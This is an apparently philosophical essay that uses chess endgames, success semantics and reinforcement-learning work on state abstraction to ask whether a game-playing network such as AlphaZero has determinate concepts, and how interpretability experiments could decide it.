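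The descriptions are no longer equivalent when something blocks the king's path. In each of these positions White has a pawn on a5 and is to move, so n = 3.

| Black's king | Black's pawn | d | Shortest clear path to a8 | Inside the square | Wins the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d5 | none | 3 | 3 moves | yes | yes |
| e5 | none | 4 | 4 moves | no | no |
| d5 | c6 | 3 | 4 moves | yes | no |

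From d5, the only three-move route to a8 goes through c6 and b7. If Black's own pawn is on c6, the king has to go around it and arrives a move late. The descriptions can also differ in the other direction. In one line of a famous 1921 study by Richard Réti, a king far outside the square still catches the pawn because the opponent's king takes two moves to capture another pawn.

Suppose a network was trained only on open-board races and has a pattern that is strong whenever the king can catch the pawn. The pattern might stand for the king being inside the square or for the king winning the race. The argument's premises seem to hold here, and they would imply that neither description is uniquely correct.

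### Natural properties

The premise that something about the agent must favour the correct ascription is plausible only if the agent's history and surroundings count as facts about it. Stich's chapter retells an example of Fodor's in which a program that simulates a chess game and another that simulates the Six Day War happen to compile to identical machine instructions. A computer goes through the same steps whichever program it runs, and nothing in those steps determines whether a given symbol refers to a bishop or a tank division. If history counts, AlphaZero's states concern chess because its training used chess positions, but this does not help to choose between the square and the race, since both are about chess.

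David Lewis rejected the premise even in this broader form. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he argued that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that share them really resemble one another. He held that if two interpretations fit a thinker's behaviour equally well, we should prefer the one that assigns the more natural properties, other things being equal. This would favour "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part". In chess, it would rule out contrived rivals to "inside the pawn's square", such as "inside the pawn's square, or White has nine queens". If the agent has never seen nine queens, we have no other reason to reject that rival.

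Whether naturalness favors the square or the race is less clear. The square has the simpler definition, since it needs only a comparison of distances, whereas the race involves every sequence of moves the two sides might play. But the result depends on the race. Promotion and the king's way of moving are human inventions, so we cannot use physics to rank the square and the race. A defender of Lewis has to decide how to measure naturalness in chess, and Egan would say that any decision reflects the theorist's interests.

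If Lewis is right, his reply defeats the no-fact claim about contrived rivals, but probably not about rivals that a chess player would take seriously. Researchers still won't know which property the network represents unless they can tell which is more natural. The reply doesn't refute the vocabulary claim either, since the most natural property that fits the network may have no human name.

### Untried positions

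Researchers can test an agent on a blocked race without waiting for one to come up in play, because a network produces an output for any arrangement of pieces. They can put Black's pawn on c6 and see whether the pattern is still strong. If the pattern disappears, it was not tracking the square, and if it stays strong, it was not reliably tracking the race. Unprofitable queen captures would help to separate rival descriptions of a threat in the same way. When two descriptions differ in some position, this kind of test can show how the agent sorts positions.

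No test position can separate descriptions that agree everywhere, such as "checkmated" and "lost, with no further move allowed". There may be no fact about which of the two concepts the agent has, but on the thin reading of concepts this seems fairly harmless, because the same responses count as mistakes under either description.

A pattern that stays strong in the blocked race is harder to interpret. The network is right about the position if the pattern stands for "inside the pawn's square", but mistaken if it stands for "wins the race". The experiment shows how the network responds, but not whether the response is an error. The same question arises when a frog snaps at a pellet, since the frog is wrong if its state means "fly" and right if it means "small dark moving thing". Testing the network on new positions can therefore show how it sorts them without refuting the claim that there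 is no fact about what the pattern stands for.

The agent's training reduces the number of rivals that can cause this trouble. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself and presumably met many blocked races. If it judged some of them wrongly at first, the results of those games would have pushed it towards the right answer. The square and the race would then disagree on some positions it met, so they would not be the kind of rivals the argument needs. For a well-trained agent, the serious rivals are more likely to differ only in positions so rare that training had little effect on how the agent judges them.

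### How the network computes the answer

Rival descriptions sometimes suggest different computations. A network could detect whether a king is inside the square by comparing the king's file and rank with the square's edges. It could work out who wins the race by marking the squares the king can reach in one move, then in two, and so on, stopping at occupied squares, until it marks a8 or runs out of time. This second computation would suit AlphaZero's layers well because they combine information from neighbouring squares.

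Researchers could test for this by altering the activations so that the network represents c6 as occupied, then checking whether it stops representing the squares beyond c6 as within the king's reach. If it did, there would be good reason to prefer "wins the race", even for a network that had never encountered a blocked race. A comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post about theories of content, makes a similar suggestion about human vision. If the visual system tracks separate objects and registers a penny as one thing, not two, that is some evidence that a person sees a penny rather than two undetached halves.

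Finding the spreading computation would therefore refute both the ignorance claim and the no-fact claim about the square and the race. But finding the comparison with the edges of the square would not show that the network's concept is the square. Chess players use the square to work out who wins the race, and a player who forgets about a blocking pawn has made a mistake about the race. A network might likewise use the geometry to evaluate races, so its method does not always determine what its output is about.

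It may help to look at how the network uses the verdict. If a strong pattern moves the value towards a draw, the network uses the pattern as information about the result, and only the race determines the result. Theories that explain content by success build on such facts. But Egan argues in *Content is pragmatic* that one of these theories, Nicholas Shea's, gets definite contents only by relying on pragmatic considerations.

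Different computations can also implement the same concept. One network might calculate max(|f|, |r|) and compare the result with n, while another might check separately that |f| ≤ n and |r| ≤ n and then combine the two answers. Their intermediate results differ, but few people would say the networks have two different concepts of the square. Anyone who uses mechanism to decide which concept an agent has must explain which differences between computations matter, and the wiring alone does not provide that explanation.

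The rival interpretations Quine raised are harder to test this way. AlphaZero's input marks which squares hold a rook in the current position and in each of the seven before it, but not which rook is which. A network could use this information by treating each position as a new arrangement of rook stages, or it could link the rook on d1 to the one that stood on a1 a move earlier. Evidence of such a link would somewhat favour "rook" over "rook stage", though a follower of Quine could redescribe the link as a relation between stages.

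### Similar representations from different training runs

If several networks start from different random weights and end up with the same representation, training would seem to favour that representation after all. McGrath and colleagues probed a second AlphaZero network and got very similar results to the first. Such agreement reduces our ignorance by ruling out descriptions that fit only chance features of one run.

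Testing more networks does not help us choose between rival concepts that fit every run equally well. On open boards, a probe for "inside the pawn's square" and a probe for "wins the race" have identical labels, so they would get identical scores on every network. The claim that there is no fact about which concept the network has would therefore still stand.

Testing the networks on blocked races would be more informative. Suppose that in nine networks out of ten the pattern disappears when a pawn stands on c6, and in the tenth it stays strong. This would be good evidence that the training procedure tends to produce a distinction that follows the race. It would not show that the tenth network had the concept of winning the race and was misapplying it, because that network might have learned to respond to the square instead. To count its response as a mistake, we would need a reason to judge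 it by what the other networks learned.

Networks might also match on a group of features as a whole but differ on the individual features in it, much as Gerasimov and colleagues found when they repeatedly decomposed a language model. The match would then be no reason to think any one way of dividing the group was correct.

Convergence among networks would not count against the vocabulary claim, and in some cases would support it. If many separately trained networks drew the same distinction, and the best human phrase for it kept failing on the same positions, the mismatch would probably not be a quirk of one network. The distinction would look like a definite one that players have not yet named.

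## The case that useful distinctions fix the agent's concepts

A network's response to a blocked pawn race counts as a mistake only if something determines what the response should track. According to success semantics, the conditions under which an agent's actions succeed or fail determine what the internal states behind those actions are about.

### From a chicken to a theory of content

Frank Ramsey suggested the idea in a few lines of his contribution to *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). A chicken that has had bad experiences with a certain kind of caterpillar stops eating that kind. We can say it believes these caterpillars are poisonous and mean only that it leaves them alone. Ramsey proposed that this behaviour is connected to poison because it is "useful if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous". In general, if some actions are useful exactly when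 p is the case, we can call them a belief that p, and the belief is true when the actions are useful.

Ramsey applied this only to simple beliefs like the chicken's, and spent the rest of the paper on beliefs that people put into words. J. T. Whyte extended it to all beliefs in "Success Semantics" (1990). His definition, which Nanay (2012) quotes in *Success semantics*, makes a belief's truth condition "that which guarantees the fulfilment of any desire by the action" that the belief and the desire would together cause. If A(B, D) is the action that belief B would cause in combination with desire D, then B's truth condition is the P for which

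P guarantees that A(B, D) fulfils D, whatever the desire D

The phrase "any desire" is important because the same belief can serve different desires. Someone who believes that a flask contains water will drink from it when thirsty, or empty it over a plant that looks dry. If "Drinking from this flask will quench my thirst" is true, only the drinking is guaranteed to succeed. The truth of "The flask contains water" comes much closer to guaranteeing that both actions succeed.

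The definition takes the contents of desires for granted. Whyte later proposed that a basic desire is for whatever outcome makes the desire go away and reinforces the behaviour that led to it. Philosophers dispute whether this account works for people, but a game agent is a simpler case because its programmers specify what counts as a win and training strengthens the tendencies that lead to one.

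### True beliefs and failed actions

Robert Brandom objected in "Unsuccessful Semantics" (1994) that true beliefs do not guarantee success. Someone may be right that they filled their flask and still go thirsty because it has a hole they don't know about. Whyte had already suggested in 1990 that people who act also believe nothing will get in their way, and the hole makes this belief false. Brandom argued that this saves the theory only by making it trivial. Nanay agrees that if we define the extra belief as whatever it takes to guarantee success, the guarantee is empty. If it is instead supposed to be a belief that people need in order to act, they often act without it, since they try things they are not sure will work.

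In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) thinks critics are too quick to call the theory trivial, because we can still learn about a belief by comparing the different actions it leads to. But he worries about obstacles that all those actions share. Suppose I believe that the water in a pot is boiling. I might cook pasta in it or use it to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C. Rotten pasta would ruin only the cooking and salt only the calibration, so my belief doesn't have to include the absence of either. But very low air pressure would ruin both. If every action I would base on the belief shares some obstacle, the theory wrongly makes the absence of that obstacle part of the belief's content. The problem is worst for animals and young children, who base few actions on each representation.

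Two later versions of the theory drop the guarantee. In Simon Blackburn's version, a part of a representation refers to a thing if and only if, when actions based on representations containing that part succeed, they typically succeed at least partly because of something about that thing. Nanay limits the theory to states that guide an action directly, such as the representation of an apple's position, size and weight that guides a reaching hand. If this representation is correct, the hand is more likely to grasp the apple, whatever else the person believes, but success isn't guaranteed because the apple could still explode.

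González de Prado Salas replies that many conditions make success more likely. A frog's snap is more likely to succeed if the fly is where the frog aims, but also if the fly is merely in the same hemisphere as the frog. The condition that raises the chance most would also require the absence of gusts of wind and falling leaves, which nobody would include in what the frog represents. Similarly, an attempt to win Black's queen is more likely to succeed if White can capture the queen, but also if the queen is merely still on the board.

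The problem of obstacles is more manageable in chess, because only the position, the rules and the opponent's replies can spoil a capture. But an agent can correctly register that it can win a queen and still lose the game, so accuracy is better described as raising the chance of winning than as guaranteeing it. *Success Semantics*, a thesis that defends the theory, applies this idea to the whole set of beliefs behind an action. For a network, the counterpart would be to start with all the activations in a layer and then compare many positions to find out what one feature contributes.

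Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives the account closest to what researchers need for game agents. Shea starts from a system's task, an outcome that the system reliably produces and that natural selection or learning has made it good at producing. The system's internal states correlate with many things. On his account, a state represents the thing whose correlation with it directly explains how the system's processing accomplishes the task. Suppose a pattern of activity in AlphaZero is strong when the king is exposed, and tends to be strong when the rooks have not moved. If acting on the pattern wins games because the king is exposed, the pattern represents the king's exposure.

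### The merging test

These theories suggest a test for game agents. Two positions fall under the same concept if the agent would lose nothing by having to treat them alike. Since positions differ in many ways at once, it is best to test one difference at a time and keep everything else fixed:

cost of merging = average result with the distinction − average result without it

If the agent responds to a difference and merging would have a cost, the difference is a useful distinction.

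Researchers in reinforcement learning study the same question, which they call state abstraction. Their agents face a Markov decision process, in which each action brings a reward and leads to a new situation. An abstraction sorts the situations into groups, and the agent works only with the groups. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) distinguishes five ways of grouping situations. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) lists them with the main results.

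| What situations in a group must have in common | Does planning with the groups always find a best policy? |
|---|---|
| The reward and the likely next situation for each action | Yes |
| The value of each action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of each action under the best policy | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action | No |

The last row may seem surprising, because an agent that already knows what to do loses nothing by merging situations that call for the same action. But an agent that is still working out what to do relies on the values of the situations its actions lead to, so merging situations with different values can mislead it.

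Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a small grid world. The agent's state consists of its horizontal and vertical position, a colour and a counter. The colour and counter are numbers the agent can raise at any time, though it gains nothing by doing so. Raising the counter always reduces its reward by 1, while raising the colour reduces it by 1 plus the current colour. An abstraction that preserves the value of every action must track the colour, because the colour affects how much reward the agent loses by raising it. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value needs just the two position coordinates. One that preserves only the best action needs just the horizontal position, but planning with that alone gives a bad policy.

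### Three positions with an enemy queen

The colour in the grid world has a counterpart in chess. The three positions in this example all have White to move and differ only in what happens if White tries to capture Black's queen. Their values are invented, on AlphaZero's scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

| Black's queen | Value of the best quiet move | Value of capturing the queen | Best move |
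|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | not legal | quiet move |
| Capturable at a loss | 0 | −0.8 | quiet move |
| Capturable at a profit | 0 | +0.8 | capture |

If the agent only has to find the best move and its value, it can treat the safe queen and the queen it could capture at a loss alike. The useful distinction is then whether White can capture the queen profitably. If the agent only has to list the legal moves, much like Othello-GPT, it can treat the two capturable queens alike, and the useful distinction is whether White can capture the queen at all. If it has to evaluate every legal move, it must distinguish all three. So which of these concepts an agent should have depends on which decisions count.

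In AlphaZero's training, the rules of chess remove illegal moves from the search, so the network loses nothing if it fails to distinguish an impossible capture from a terrible one. That favours the concept of a profitable capture. But a bad capture may become a good one. If White can drive away the piece that defends the queen, a quiet move that does so may be strong where the capture is legal but bad, and pointless where it is impossible. A network that treated the two positions as the same would then value that move wrongly in at least one of them.

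Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of how such groupings depend on what the agent has to evaluate. They study agents that learn a model of their environment, consisting of a reward r for each action and the probabilities p of what happens next. To evaluate a policy π, such an agent repeatedly applies the Bellman update

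T v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here s is the current situation, A is the action that π selects, S′ is the situation that follows, and v is a function that gives each situation a value. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The update adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next situation.

Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. Adding policies or functions can rule out models that were equivalent before, but it can never make more models equivalent. If the sets include everything, only a perfect model of the environment is left. Grimm and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much freedom remains when the rewards are known. With n situations, a actions, m independent policies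 and k independent functions, the equivalent models form a space with at most

n(na − mk)

dimensions. For three situations, two actions and two policies, the limit is 12 dimensions with one function, 6 with two and 0 with three. With three functions, then, nothing about the environment is left open.

An agent with only a few things to evaluate can therefore manage with a much cruder model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that conventional methods of learning a model ignore what the model is for, and so may include details irrelevant to the task. AlphaZero doesn't learn a model, because its programmers gave it the rules, but the same point applies to its concepts. How finely it needs to divide positions depends on what it has to evaluate.

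The merging test must allow a small loss. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, note that exact abstraction is useless in environments where no two situations are alike. They study groupings of nearly identical situations, which can keep the loss within a known limit. Such a tolerance makes the boundaries of concepts somewhat arbitrary. With a tolerance of 0.1, an agent could merge positions worth 0 and 0.08, or positions worth 0.08 and 0.16, but not those worth 0 and 0.16, so it could put the middle position in either group.

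### Better labels and missing names

The merging test explains why Othello-GPT's activations fit the label "mine" better than "black". If every disc in an Othello position changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. A network that has to predict those moves can therefore treat the two positions alike without predicting any worse. Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" gives both positions the same description, whereas labelling them black and white adds a distinction the network doesn't need.

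In Go, merging such a pair would lose some useful information. White usually receives extra points to compensate for moving second, so swapping the colours can change who is winning. A Go agent might therefore use relative labels for most purposes but still need to represent which colour it is playing, which researchers could test.

The test also allows a machine concept to be real without having a human name. Treating two groups of positions as the same can lose games even if nobody has a word for the difference between them. Suppose researchers removed one of Schut and colleagues' unlabelled concept vectors from AlphaZero's activations while keeping the activations within their normal range. If AlphaZero then won fewer games, this would be evidence that the vector captures a useful distinction, even if no grandmaster could describe it.

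### An agent with only one goal

Whyte's definition uses a variety of desires to narrow down what a belief is about, but AlphaZero has only one goal. Suppose a state of the network makes it capture a queen on d5 with a rook. The capture succeeds if it wins the game, so the state seems to mean "this move wins". Any other state that leads to the same move would then have the same content, whether it responds to king safety, a fork or a passed pawn.

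This is a plausible account of the network's output. González de Prado Salas accepts that success conditions may suit instrumental beliefs, such as the belief that I can drink from this glass, and a high probability for a move seems to have similar content. The account is less plausible for the features in earlier layers, which are supposed to be about the position.

A defender can vary the agent's other states instead of its goal. Nanay describes the method as solving simultaneous equations. Belief B₁ leads to one action when combined with B₂ and B₃, and to another when combined with B₄ and B₅. The content of B₁ is what it contributes to the success of both actions. Suppose a feature is active whenever White can profitably capture a queen on d5. It favours taking with the rook when White has a rook on d1, and with the knight when White has a knight on c3. If White is in check, it might favour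 a reply that keeps the queen under attack. The feature can't mean that any particular one of these moves wins, because the moves differ, but they have the queen on d5 in common.

This reply works well against "this move wins", but it doesn't rule out some other interpretations. All of these moves make sense only because winning a queen usually helps to win the game. A human player who notices that a queen is hanging could use that knowledge to win, to lose on purpose, or to warn a beginner. AlphaZero does only the first. Nothing it does seems to show whether it represents "White can profitably capture the queen on d5" or "there is a chance on d5 to improve White's prospects of winning".

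Grimm and colleagues' results show that having more functions to evaluate would rule out more of the rivals. AlphaZero has had more than one such function, since the value of a position changed as its play improved during training, but all of them measured the prospects of winning. Researchers could retrain the last layers for another goal, such as losing as quickly as possible, and see which features were still useful. González de Prado Salas objects to a similar proposal about people, arguing that if we credit agents with actions they are not disposed to perform, the contents we attribute to them will depend on which actions we add.

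### Descriptions that are equally useful

If two descriptions are true of exactly the same positions, acting on one is as useful as acting on the other, so no merging test can separate "checkmated" from "lost, with no further move allowed".

Nanay accepts this consequence for the states that guide action. Archibald Leach was the film actor Cary Grant's real name. If Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, the state that guides her hand would guide it equally well towards Cary Grant. Nanay says it is the same state with the same content. It represents where the man's face is and how far away, while Judy's beliefs and intentions represent who he is.

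That answer does not work for every kind of belief. Ramsey remarked in the same paper that someone could know that Caesar had died without knowing that he had been murdered, although his death and his murder were one event. For beliefs that people express in words, the description clearly matters. AlphaZero has no counterpart to Judy's belief about who the man is, so the finer distinction may not describe anything in it.

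### Useless distinctions and changing circumstances

Networks also encode distinctions that don't help them play. A probe might decode whether the queen is on a light square even if the network doesn't use that information. Success semantics then implies that the network lacks the concept, which seems right.

A distinction that the agent acts on without benefit is a harder case. Suppose a network plays more cautiously whenever its rooks are still in the corners, but wins no more games by doing so. The merging test implies that the distinction is not a concept. A defender of the test could call it a habit, or say that the network's state for an unsafe king was activated by mistake. The second answer works only if acting on that state has helped in other cases.

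The drop in performance after merging can also understate how much a network relies on a distinction. If the network has two ways of computing the same thing, removing one may have no effect because the other takes over, so researchers would have to remove both. They could instead train a new network without access to the distinction, but this would show whether such an agent needs it rather than whether the existing one depends on it.

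The cost also depends on which positions come up. Suppose the agent has to treat the two capturable queens alike. If nine in ten captures are profitable, its best policy is always to capture, for an average of

0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64

If capturing gains 0.8 in one kind of position and loses 0.8 in another, and not capturing scores 0, an agent that can tell the two apart captures only in the first kind. When that kind makes up 90% of cases, this agent averages 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An agent that can't tell them apart averages at most 0.64, by always capturing, which is 0.08 lower. When the two kinds are equally common, the first agent averages 0.4 and the second averages 0 whether it captures or not, so the difference is five times as large.

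The distinction's usefulness depends on the opponent and on the amount of search. Against a player who never punished a bad capture, both captures would be good and the distinction would be useless. If the search always looked far enough ahead to find the punishment, there would be less need for the network itself to recognise it.

One response is that the agent's history determines its concepts. In Ruth Millikan's theory, which González de Prado Salas compares with Blackburn's, the content of an animal's state depends on the conditions that explain why the mechanism behind it worked well enough for natural selection to preserve it. For AlphaZero, the relevant history would be its training, in which it played against itself with a fixed amount of search for each move. The concept would then stay the same when AlphaZero met a weaker opponent, even if the distinction no longer helped. The drawback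 is that two networks with identical weights could have different concepts if they had been trained differently.

### Room for error

An agent can clearly be right and still lose, or win despite being wrong. This is hard to explain if an agent's state is true whenever the action it leads to succeeds. González de Prado Salas imagines someone who wrongly believes that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but whose watch is an hour fast, so he catches it anyway. A chess agent might likewise capture a queen at a loss and win because its opponent failed to punish the mistake.

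Success semantics can allow for such cases if the general pattern of successes, rather than the result of each action, fixes a state's content. A state stands for a profitable capture if acting on it has usually succeeded because such a capture was available. It can then be wrong on a particular occasion, whatever the final result.

The pawn race is a harder case. Suppose a network trained only on open boards treats races as drawn whenever a certain pattern is strong, even when a pawn blocks the king and it loses the race. This failure suggests that the pattern stands for "the king wins the race" and that the network has made a mistake. But someone who thinks the pattern stands for "the king is inside the pawn's square" can reply that the blocking pawn is an unforeseen obstacle, like the hole in the flask. Brandom's objection applies again, because the theory must distinguish conditions that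 belong to the content from mere obstacles.

Blackburn's and Shea's versions offer a reason to prefer the race. On open boards, treating the position as drawn worked because the king caught the pawn, and being inside the square helped only because it meant the king would catch the pawn. But by the same reasoning, catching the pawn helped only because it saved the game, so perhaps the pattern just means "drawn". These two readings would differ on some training positions if the network had also trained on positions where Black catches the pawn but loses for another reason, but not if it had trained only on positions with kings and a single pawn.

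Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that theories of this kind tie content so closely to success that content cannot explain success. If "White can win the queen" only means that certain moves tend to work, then saying they worked because White could win the queen explains little. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* argues that attributing content can still make good explanations available. In chess, the objection is strongest against "this move wins". Explaining which piece White could capture, and why Black could not recapture, is much more informative than saying that the move succeeded.

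### The parts of the network that use a feature

Defenders can also assign a feature a more specific content by asking what it does for the parts of the network that use it. Millikan calls the part of an organism that acts on a representation the representation's consumer. The frog's digestive system benefits only if the tongue brings in food, so a theory focused on consumers supports "food" over "small dark moving thing" as the content.

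A later layer can be a consumer of features from earlier ones. Lin and colleagues describe a feature for squares that an enemy rook defends. When they copied its activity onto the target square of a capture, the capture became less probable. If later layers use this feature to avoid captures that lose material, they do this job properly only when a rook really defends the square. "A rook defends this square" is therefore a better description of the feature than "do not move here", since other parts of the network may use it differently, for example to decide which enemy pieces are tied to defending.

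This answers the problem of the single goal more convincingly than changing the goal would. The agent has only one goal, but its parts have many jobs, and training has shaped each part according to its effect on the output. A feature with several consumers has to work for all of them, so varying the consumers can narrow the feature's content, much as varying desires narrows a belief's content on Whyte's account.

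However, researchers have to decide which groups of weights in a network count as a single consumer with one job. Where each layer adds its corrections to its input, any later layer might read a feature. Two consumers may also use the same feature differently. One might use it as a sign that White can capture the queen, and another as a sign that Black is losing. If no single condition serves both, the theory implies that the feature has either two contents or a vaguer one. Egan could reply that researchers are again choosing the content that suits their explanation. But what the network does at least limits their choice, because they do not decide whether removing a feature disrupts a particular computation.

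### How fine-grained the contents are

According to success semantics, an agent's concepts are about as fine as the differences between positions that affected its results. This answers the indeterminacy argument wherever two rival descriptions disagreed on positions that came up in training and affected the agent's results. The argument works only if nothing about the agent favours one description over the other, but in these cases the agent's successes do. If AlphaZero met many blocked races and learned to judge them correctly, the race describes its concept better than the square does.

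If two descriptions agree on every possible position, the theory treats them as two ways of stating the same content, so neither is more correct than the other. Philosophers who think that "checkmated" and "lost, with no further move allowed" are different concepts will regard this as giving up on the question. But for a chick or a chess program there may be nothing more to say, and Ramsey offered the idea only for beliefs of this simple kind.

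The argument still applies to descriptions that differ only in positions too rare to have affected training. Success semantics can exclude some of these. The pattern in the pawn race does not stand for "the king catches the pawn, or White has nine queens", because treating a position as drawn would fail against nine queens. But "the king catches the pawn, and White does not have nine queens" fits the conditions for success even better than "the king catches the pawn". To exclude it, a defender of success semantics has to treat the nine queens as an obstacle to success rather than part of the content, and nothing in the network's record of wins and losses requires that.
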